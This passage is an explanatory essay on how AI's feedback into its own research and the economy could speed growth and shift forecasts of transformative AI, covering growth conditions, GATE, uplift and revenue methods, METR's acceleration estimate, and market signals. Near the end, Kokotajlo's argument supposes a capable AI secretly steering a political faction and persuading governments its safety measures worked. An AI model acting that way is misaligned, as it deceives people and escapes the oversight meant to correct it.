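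The 33 years come from dividing 1 by the product of the starting growth rate (0.1) and the amount by which λε exceeds β (0.3). If technology started out growing ten times as fast, the singularity would come after 3.3 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know the starting growth rate as well as the strength of the feedback.

### Several loops at once

AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do in a year, can grow in several ways. Better software gets more work out of each chip, better chips do more work for the same money, and a richer economy buys more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine these routes into a single condition for explosive growth, meaning growth at a rate that itself keeps rising:

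fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated in one part of the economy, and each β is the rate at which progress gets harder in one field of research. Each term gives the percentage by which AI labour eventually grows along one route after an initial 1 per cent rise.

| Term | What AI has automated | How it leads to more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Production of goods and services | Higher output pays for more chips |
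| fS/βS | Research on AI software | Each chip does more work |
| fH/βH | Research on computer hardware | Each dollar buys more computing |
| fA/((1 − α)βA) | All other research | Higher TFP raises output, which pays for more chips |

In the last term, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Dividing by 1 − α converts the rise in TFP into the larger rise in output.

The formula sets λ to 1. Past data give only the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ would leave the thresholds unchanged, but growth would take longer to accelerate.

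Estimates from past research put β at about 1 for AI software, 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. With a capital share of 40 per cent, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

| What AI automates | Share needed |
|---|---|
| The same share of everything | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |
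| Production of goods and services only | 100% |
| All other research only | Not enough even at 100% |

Hardware makes the biggest difference, accounting for two thirds of the total in the first row, because chips have improved quickly with little extra effort. With the illustrative β of 0.8 for chips measured by their usefulness, the threshold would rise from 13 to 26 per cent for automating everything and from 20 to 80 per cent for hardware research alone.

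In the formula, a task counts as automated only if AI does it by itself, so that the economy can do more of it by running more AI. The thresholds are therefore different from adoption figures, which are easy to confuse with them. A chip designer who uses a chatbot for half of her tasks, but writes the requests and checks every answer, has not automated half of her job. Tasks are also weighted by their share of costs, so automating many cheap ones adds little to the automated share.

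Chip designers have used computers for decades without causing explosive growth. The estimate of β for chips already includes whatever help designers got from faster computers, because it compares actual progress with actual research spending. The f for hardware should therefore count only additional automation.

### Six years to a singularity

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in every other sector. The model reaches a singularity within six years of AI taking over software research, but it doesn't predict when AI will take over that research.

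With the values of β above, the terms for this case add up to about 1.33: 1 from software, 0.25 from hardware, 0.05 from production and 0.03 from other research. Software alone would only just keep growth steady, so the small amount of automation elsewhere makes growth accelerate.

The result depends heavily on how hard it is to improve AI software. If β for software were 1.2, the total would fall to about 1.16, half as far above 1, and by the rule for a single loop the singularity would take roughly twice as long. If β were 2.7, the highest estimate from past algorithmic progress, the total would be 0.7 and no explosion would follow. Six years is also a short time in the chip industry, where an advanced factory takes four or five years to build and a new chip design adds no AI labour until someone can manufacture it.

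### A calibration of the core loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Their calculation covers only the core feedback loop between AI and its algorithms. It leaves out improvements in chips, which are the strongest term in the other condition.

They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines models' results on many tests. Across past models, 1 per cent more training computation was associated with a score about 0.065 points higher. They assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, because both have recently grown about threefold a year.

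A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. To produce another 1 per cent gain, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so AI progress would be self-sustaining if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the true figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9 per cent per point, which implies that the strength of the core loop is about 0.6. Reaching the threshold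 would have required a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only the engineers' part of the research. If labour contributes a third of research effort, in line with its share of costs, a fourfold gain for the staff raises total effort by only 59 per cent. That is about 3 per cent per point, which lowers the strength of the loop to about 0.2.

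But an average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as productive over the first 8 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last 8, the recent gain would be 16 per cent per point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

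The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises from 15 to about 18 per cent per point. If it grows tenfold, as one estimate for the whole training process suggests, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent figure would then exceed the threshold, but the 3 per cent figure would not.

It is also unclear whether better algorithms can replace computing power, since many past gains have mainly helped very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that help large runs because their computing power kept growing. If chips became scarce, researchers or their AI systems might look for methods that work well in small runs, though there is no way to tell from past data how many such methods exist.

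Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment at METR which suggests that simply running more AI agents has limited value so far. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People's improvements cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but kept coming as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run on one kind of problem, so newer models could easily do better.

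### Adding money to the loop

When AI raises output, and output pays for more computing, the condition has extra terms. In simplified form, Cunningham and colleagues require that

core loop + loop through training computation and data + loop through computing for research > 1

Both economic loops begin when AI raises economic output. In the training loop, the extra money buys computing and data that directly improve AI. In the research loop, it buys computing to run experiments and AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms.

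Cunningham and colleagues did not calibrate these economic loops, citing simplicity as one reason. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Including the loops would require five more elasticities, among them the effect of AI's abilities on GDP, for which they find little direct evidence. Leaving the loops out doesn't show that they are weak, since a slow loop can still be strong. Each term adds to the total, so omitting some can only make self-sustaining acceleration look further away.

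A rough calculation shows how much the omitted terms might add. Let y be the percentage by which output rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If spending on computing rises in line with output, the training loop adds y to the total, ignoring data. Computing makes up about two thirds of research costs, so the research loop adds about 0.67y. With a core loop of 0.6, the total exceeds 1 if y is above about 0.24.

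Comparing the growth of output with the growth of effective compute gives an estimate of y. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown roughly 13-fold a year. The illustrative calculation in the table uses half a percentage point a year for AI's effect on GDP, near the top of what surveys of workers suggest, and a threefold yearly rise for AI companies' revenue.

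| What "output" means | Yearly growth credited to AI | y | Added to the core loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.5% | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| AI companies' revenue | Threefold | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The GDP loop adds almost nothing at present. The revenue loop would bring the total to 1.3, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But that total assumes better models caused all the growth in revenue, and some of it would have happened anyway as more customers discovered existing models. If better models account for half of the growth in log revenue, the total is 0.95. If they account for all of it but the strength of the core loop is only 0.2, the total is 0.9.

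The revenue loop also can't stay this strong, because AI revenue can't grow faster than GDP once AI's share of the economy stops rising. Acceleration funded by revenue would therefore fade unless AI had by then become much better at research or begun to make GDP grow much faster.

Local politics can also weaken the economic loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them.

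### Faster algorithms without a faster economy

Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" acceleration, in which the core loop keeps running even though AI's broader abilities lag behind. For example, an AI system could become excellent at making training code run faster while remaining mediocre at nursing, negotiation or site management.

Whether the broad abilities that matter to most employers also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks. If the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 15 per cent each time efficiency doubles, the core loop sustains itself. But if the effect of a given improvement on broad abilities falls by 29 per cent with each doubling, the growth rate of those abilities is multiplied by 1.15 × 0.71, or about 0.82, each time, so their growth keeps slowing even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

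If broad abilities depend on scarce data, such as records of how experienced people handle difficult customers, the economic loops would remain weak however quickly the algorithms advanced. But progress on narrow abilities could also improve broad ones. An AI system trying to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful in almost any job.

Even narrow acceleration may be brief. If the code that runs calculations on chips is already 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process, then progress stalls because the other parts have not changed. A few months of very rapid progress would look the same at first whether they were a spurt or the start of a lasting acceleration.

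### GATE and its default run

The models so far treat automation as given. *GATE* (2025), a simulation built by Epoch AI, instead calculates how quickly automation happens from the amount that society invests. It follows the loop in four steps:

1. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings.
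2. The investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which the planner divides between training AI and running it.
3. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks, and running more copies gets more of those tasks done.
4. The extra work raises output, which gives the planner more to invest.

The third step assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation automates the same additional share of tasks. If automation starts with a training run of a certain size and is complete with one ten billion times as large, each tenfold increase automates another 10 per cent of tasks. Users can change the starting point and the gap between the two runs, but in the standard version AI eventually automates every task.

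GATE includes some frictions. Building capacity quickly costs more than building it slowly, hardware and software research have diminishing returns, and tasks that AI can't yet perform limit production.

In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. The planner achieves this through investment on an unprecedented scale. Epoch AI reports that optimal AI investment in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, more than 30 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend on fixed assets in 2026.

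Epoch AI describes some of the predictions as unrealistic, including the default run's immediate use of 20 per cent of world output. It also warns that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, when in practice AI would need robots and other equipment for many of them. But the model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including it would make growth faster.

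The planner also knows exactly how much automation each training run will bring and cares about everyone's income. Real investors are uncertain and keep only part of the benefit. *GATE* has optional settings for uncertainty and for investors who ignore the wider benefits of research, and both reduce investment. Even with these settings, *GATE* leaves out competition between AI companies and shortages of training data.

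Epoch AI sees the $25 trillion figure as a sign that the world may be investing far too little in AI, but the model may equally be overstating the returns. If a large part of those returns were as certain as the planner believes, private investors would have good reason to spend much more than they do, even without capturing all the benefits. The default run is better read as an estimate of what an economy could do if full automation were possible and everybody knew it than as a forecast of 2027.

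The simulation shows that very rapid growth doesn't require AI to speed up research across the whole economy. In GATE, AI has no effect on total factor productivity (TFP). Output grows because people can build AI workers faster than the human workforce can grow. Once AI does all the work, doubling the machines roughly doubles output, unless land or other fixed resources limit production. Growth can then stay high without rising further, so it would count as explosive under a threshold of 30 per cent a year but not under the stricter definition, which requires the growth rate to keep rising.

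### The argument before 2026

Tom Davidson set out the case for explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, and considered it plausible this century if AI could do nearly all the work that people do.

Part of the argument was that, for thousands of years, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems even if people don't have more children. The historical evidence is weak, since figures for world output before about 1800 are mostly guesses. But the economic reasoning doesn't depend on those figures, and the fY term in the 2026 condition describes much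 the same process.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who co-wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, emphasised bottlenecks in his review of Davidson's report. Computers have become vastly more powerful since the 1960s, yet growth in the richest economies has not sped up. If enormous progress in one kind of work could make growth explode across the whole economy, we should already have seen some sign of it from computing.

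Cunningham and colleagues cite a later paper by Jones on the same problem within research. If AI labour grows much faster than the number of human researchers, each additional unit becomes less useful, because the parts of the work that only people can do hold up the rest.

### How fast automation has to advance

The 13 per cent threshold is based on the assumption that an economy can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with plenty of another. Charles Jones argues that it often can't. In his work with Christopher Tonetti, tasks are weak links, like the home inspector's visits, and output depends most on those that improve most slowly.

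The difference is very large. In the illustrative table below, AI does an unlimited amount of every task it has automated, and people do the rest. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5), so a task's share of total costs falls as the task gets cheaper. Each figure is the greatest possible increase in the economy's total labour input.

| Share of tasks automated | If people can't change jobs | If people move to the remaining tasks |
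|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 times | 1.32 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating 13 per cent of all tasks is enough for explosive growth in the earlier calculation, but here it raises labour input by at most about a third, even with infinitely many AI workers. Any fixed level of automation below 100 per cent limits labour input, so explosive growth is impossible if automation stops before then.

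Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation keeps advancing fast enough. The table also supports this, because the ceiling rises steeply as the last tasks that only people can do disappear. If people can change jobs, halving the share of such tasks raises the ceiling fourfold. Halving it every ten years lets labour input grow by about 15 per cent a year. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving must take less time than the one before, for example ten years, then five, then two and a half.

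The disagreement is therefore mostly about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base their projections on how automation has affected growth in the past. In their model, faster growth makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise be. These estimates are reasonable if AI takes over tasks about as gradually as earlier machines did, but they would be far too low if AI learned most remaining office work within a few years and robots soon followed. Davidson and colleagues' conclusions depend on automation speeding up in this way, and no country has yet experienced anything similar.

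The bottleneck argument also holds if AI could do the last tasks but people insist on a human judge, or the law requires a doctor's signature. New work can have the same effect. If half of all existing tasks disappear but new ones that only people can do take their place, the human share of work doesn't fall and the ceiling doesn't rise. *GATE* can't test this possibility, because its list of tasks is fixed and AI eventually does all of them.

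## Turning the feedback into a change of dates

Suppose a milestone requires a fixed amount of some input, such as training compute, and the input grows at a steady continuous rate g. If the industry has an amount I today and the milestone requires K, the wait is

T = ln(K/I) / g

If something raises the input by a fraction x, now and at every later date, the industry starts from (1 + x)I instead. The wait gets shorter by

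ln(1 + x) / g

K cancels out, so a forecaster can estimate the change in the date without knowing how much compute transformative AI needs, which is one of the hardest things to estimate.

### Extra money and faster research

If GDP grows one percentage point faster for five years, it ends up about 5 per cent larger. If AI budgets keep their share of GDP, they also become about 5 per cent larger. If compute triples every year, the growth rate g is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the extra money brings the milestone forward by 0.049/1.10 years, or 16 days. If inputs grow only 44 per cent a year, the extra money brings it forward by about seven weeks. The extra money matters less when inputs grow quickly because the industry would soon have had the same amount anyway.

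Including algorithms doesn't change the 16 days much. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, 5 per cent more training compute saves only 8 days by itself. But the budget also pays for more experiments, and if λ/β is 1, these eventually make algorithms 5 per cent more efficient, so the total saving is again 16 days.

AI companies' revenue can change budgets by much more than 5 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. After a year at the higher rate, revenue would be 70 per cent higher than after a year at the lower rate. If only half of that gain (in logarithms) reaches research because of chip shortages, compute would be 30 per cent larger and the milestone would come about three months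 sooner.

Direct help with research can save more time still, because it raises the growth rate itself. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a milestone four years away needs 9⁴, or 6,561, times today's effective compute. If AI then makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, efficiency grows 5.2-fold a year and effective compute 15.6-fold, so the milestone arrives in 3.2 years.

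The table shows how much sooner a milestone would arrive in these illustrative cases, assuming the larger budgets are already in place.

| Change | Milestone 2 years away | 4 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budgets 5% larger | 16 days | 16 days | 16 days |
| AI budgets 30% larger | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast | 5 months | 10 months | 2 years |
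| Algorithmic research 3 times as fast | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |

A larger budget brings every milestone forward by the same amount of time, but faster research brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. For the same reason, a lasting slowdown in compute growth delays milestones by years in the forecasts of Whitfill and colleagues.

Most forecasters spread their probabilities over many dates. If every date moves 16 days earlier, someone who gives transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next few years should raise her probability for any particular deadline by less than half a percentage point. If research becomes 1.5 times as fast, her later dates move much further than her earlier ones. A date two years away moves to 1.6 years away, and one twenty years away moves to 16.

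The ten-month saving assumes that research stays 1.5 times as fast for 3.2 years. This is demanding because, with β at 1, faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster. If AI raises research effort by 50 per cent once and then helps no further, algorithmic efficiency settles at 50 per cent above its old path, and the four-year milestone arrives only about two months early. To keep research 1.5 times as fast for the whole period, AI would have to raise total effort from 1.5 times to almost 9 times what it would otherwise have been. Forecasters therefore need to know how fast AI's help is growing as well as how large it is now.

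### Feedback that the trend already contains

Recent growth in AI compute already includes chips that AI companies bought with their revenue, and recent algorithmic progress includes work that AI helped with. A forecaster who extrapolates these trends and then adds the full effect of the feedback counts the existing feedback twice. She should change her date only if she expects the feedback to get stronger or weaker.

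Suppose AI made algorithmic research 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI during the years a forecaster used to measure the trend, and now makes it 1.5 times as fast. Algorithmic research is then 1.25 times as fast as the trend. If it accounts for half of overall progress and the other half stays on trend, a milestone four years away arrives in about 3.6 years. Applying the whole factor of 1.5 would give 3.2 years and nearly double the time saved.

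The same mistake can enter a model through its calibration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explained in August 2026 that its model had treated the current rate of progress as the rate people would have achieved without AI. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold in a year with AI's help but would have grown sixfold without it. If the length of tasks that AI could complete quadrupled that year, the model would attribute the quadrupling to sixfold growth. It would then predict that each year of ninefold growth makes tasks 5.5 times as long, although ninefold growth had actually made them four times as long. The group dropped the assumption because it made the model predict full automation of coding too early.

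Extrapolating a trend can also leave out feedback that is getting stronger. If AI's help with research is growing, a forecast that assumes a constant growth rate will underestimate progress, even though that rate already includes the help AI has given so far.

### From spending assumptions to feedback models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, partly through comparisons with biology. She then used forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend to estimate when that much compute would be affordable.

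In her main spending assumptions, the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy, in the early 2040s. Until then, a larger GDP would not change the date of a given training run. After that, if hardware prices halved every two and a half years, a 5 per cent larger GDP would bring the run forward by about two months, or less if algorithms were also improving.

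These inputs did not depend on how useful AI became, so a useful system could neither attract more investment nor help design its successor. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework kept a compute requirement but added both effects. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks in the economy and in research on chips and software, and investors spend more as it becomes more useful. The feedback is weak while AI can do only a few tasks, so it has little effect on when the first widely useful systems arrive. It mostly shortens the time between those systems and full automation.

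How much AI speeds up research before full automation can still change forecast dates a great deal. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

The group's August 2026 update forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimated this date from METR's time horizons, but it was unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. The update added two more methods.

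One method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simple version assumes that the part AI adds, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the update's three authors, put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with the added part doubling every five months, and expected an Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reached 20. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how changing each input changes the wait.

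| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lowest estimate he takes from METR's trial, as roughly a lower bound for the uplift. Using an uplift of 2 instead makes the part that AI adds 25 times as large, but changes the wait by less than two years. Errors in the doubling time matter more because they affect every doubling.

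The evidence on the doubling time is weak. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later, which implies that the added output (the uplift minus 1) doubles about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. But the first figure is the median for a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is the geometric mean of a later survey. If the second group was more enthusiastic, the estimated doubling time is too short. Exaggeration matters less if it stays constant. For example, if people always claim twice the added output they get, the estimated doubling time is still correct.

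One reader of the update objected that a speed-up, however large, does not show that AI can work without human programmers. A team might produce 20 times as much code with AI and still need one person to notice when a program solves the wrong problem. Uplift measures how well people work with AI, so it does not show whether an AI meets the definition of an Automated Coder, which depends on what happens without those people.

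The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it builds an Automated Coder. For example, a company with revenue of $81 billion a year would reach a threshold of $1 trillion in 1.4 years if its revenue grew sixfold each year, which is near the middle of the range the forecasters use. At threefold growth, it would take 2.3 years.

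The model uses revenue as a sign of what AI can do. It accounts for growth in compute separately, so an extra adjustment for the chips the company will buy with its revenue would count that growth twice. Revenue can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as the company giving customers a larger share of its chips.

The update reports that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all give similar dates, and calls this somewhat encouraging. But the same three authors chose the inputs for each method, and one of them had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his. They acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views. All three methods also feed into the same model of how fast AI improves, so an error in that model would affect every date.

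The wider economy plays little part in the model. Eli Lifland, another author, adjusts its results by hand to allow for AI that automates chip production and the rest of the economy, which makes progress faster after the Automated Coder arrives. The group's forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so anyone who expects long pauses would also need to move the dates later.

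### A measured acceleration

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. In their main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

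METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. A milestone four years away at the old pace would arrive in 3.6 years at 1.1 times that pace, 2.9 years at 1.4 times and 1.4 years at 2.9 times.

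Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had good reason to be careful with its conclusions and published its doubts along with them, so the estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

A doubling in the speed of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that gain by working backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. Since training compute did not speed up, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour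 must have become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. She raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive, which Cotra considers a surprisingly close match. The match is weak confirmation, because people answered the polls with little effort and METR regards the results as very weak evidence. The required gain also depends heavily on how much labour matters. If labour contributes only a third of research effort, in line with its share of costs, the required gain is the cube of the algorithmic speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

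The assessment changed some forecasts by years. The AI Futures Project published another update on 10 November 2026. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Doubling the pace explains only part of that change. The middle of 2030 was about 3.6 years away in November 2026, and halving that gives late 2028. A date in 2027 also requires the acceleration to continue, or AI to be closer to the milestone than Lifland had thought.

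METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. Its finding supports expecting further acceleration. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is too short to show whether the acceleration will compound, especially when the increase could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

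How far a forecast should move also depends on what the forecaster expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's figure greatly surprised him. Thezvi changed his own views only a little because he had already believed the companies' claims about their progress. Someone who had shortened her timeline after reading the staff surveys should not shorten it by the full amount again after reading METR's report.

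### Growth figures as evidence

A high growth figure can change a forecast far more as evidence of when transformative AI will arrive than through its effect on AI budgets. For example, a forecaster might see a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives around 2030 and a 70 per cent chance that it arrives around 2045. She expects productivity to grow 2.6 per cent this year if the earlier date is right and 2 per cent if the later one is. Growth usually differs from her expectation by about 1 percentage point for unrelated reasons.

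If growth turns out to be 3 per cent, that result was about 1.5 times as likely under the fast hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

(30/70) × 1.5 ≈ 0.65

Odds of 0.65 to 1 are a probability of 39 per cent. Her average date moves about 17 months earlier, from mid-2040 to early 2039. The same figure also implies AI budgets 1 per cent larger than under the slow hypothesis, which brings the date forward by about three days if compute triples every year.

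US output per hour grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In this example, that figure would lower the probability of the fast hypothesis from 30 to 28 per cent.

The update is only as reliable as the growth predictions behind it. A strong growth figure should not change her mind if data-centre construction would raise growth equally under both hypotheses, or if she thinks the most important AI systems would arrive before growth speeds up.

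### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that this last possibility is quite likely. He cares about the date of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's abilities would cause both this loss and any acceleration in growth, but the two could require different abilities and follow them after different delays. He does not claim to know which would come first, but he thinks anyone who expects them to happen at the same time has to explain why.

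Speeding up the world economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than people in a great many jobs, and may also require new products, robots and factories. Gaining political power might require much less. Kokotajlo imagines a single very capable system that secretly directs a political faction, even though it costs a million dollars a day to run, far too much for ordinary work. A dangerous AI system might only have to persuade governments that its safety measures had worked, when many respected people already believed they had. Rival countries could also keep their best AI secret, so it would add little to economic output.

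Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850. He warns against relying too much on this comparison, and people could probably find others that support the opposite conclusion.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects clearer economic signs. In his version of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles in a single year. He expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so they can use each generation before a much better one exists. There are also many more ways for AI to be useful than to take power, which is a reason to expect some of the useful ones first. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not visibly accelerate until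 AI has automated perhaps 30 per cent of people's tasks, and that by then AI could probably do at least one of the dangerous things.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of each view. AI companies' sales have multiplied well before any identifiable point of no return, so there has been an economic sign. But it appeared in company accounts rather than in national productivity, which grew at an ordinary rate in the same year that METR found progress at Anthropic had doubled. A forecaster who waited for GDP to accelerate would have missed both the sales growth and the faster progress.

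Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies is a much better guide than GDP. Market value reflects what investors expect, so it can rise years before output does. It is also erratic. For example, investors' valuations of Anthropic fell sharply in the autumn of 2026.

### What interest rates imply

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a different market signal, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Real rates should therefore be high if investors expect AI to cause explosive growth or human extinction soon. Long-term real rates were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

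A standard formula links the rate to expectations:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If everybody expected growth of 30 per cent, it would be 31 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction would add 5 points.

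Company valuations are harder to interpret than interest rates, which should rise whether people expect transformative AI to turn out well or badly. Transformative AI may raise a company's future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

The argument is strongest against the idea that markets are confident of transformative AI, because smaller probabilities would raise interest rates much less. Suppose investors believe there is a probability p that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, AI will have either killed them or made them so rich that the money hardly matters. They then value the payment only in the remaining cases, so the yearly interest rate rises by −ln(1 − p)/30. A probability of 30 per cent adds 1.2 percentage points, 50 per cent adds 2.3, and 90 per cent adds 7.7. Real yields on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 3 percentage points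 between 2021 and 2023 while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, so a change of 1 or 2 points is hard to attribute to AI.

Critics also doubt that bond prices contain much information about AI. An investor who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors come to agree with her before the money stops mattering. Chow and colleagues can reply that she should still want to borrow and spend now, which would push rates up, but most people cannot borrow large sums at the rates governments pay. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If AI creates new things worth buying, as in Trammell's example of the steppe, extra money stays more useful to people as they get richer, and rates rise less than the formula implies.

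Rising interest rates would also be ambiguous. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and that borrowing can raise rates whether or not the data centres ever produce transformative AI.

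## Checking the estimates against what happened

Economists have been forecasting generative AI's effect on growth since early 2023, so some of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened. A fair comparison needs a prediction made before the outcome, a defined measure such as US output per hour, an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and a rule for handling revised data.

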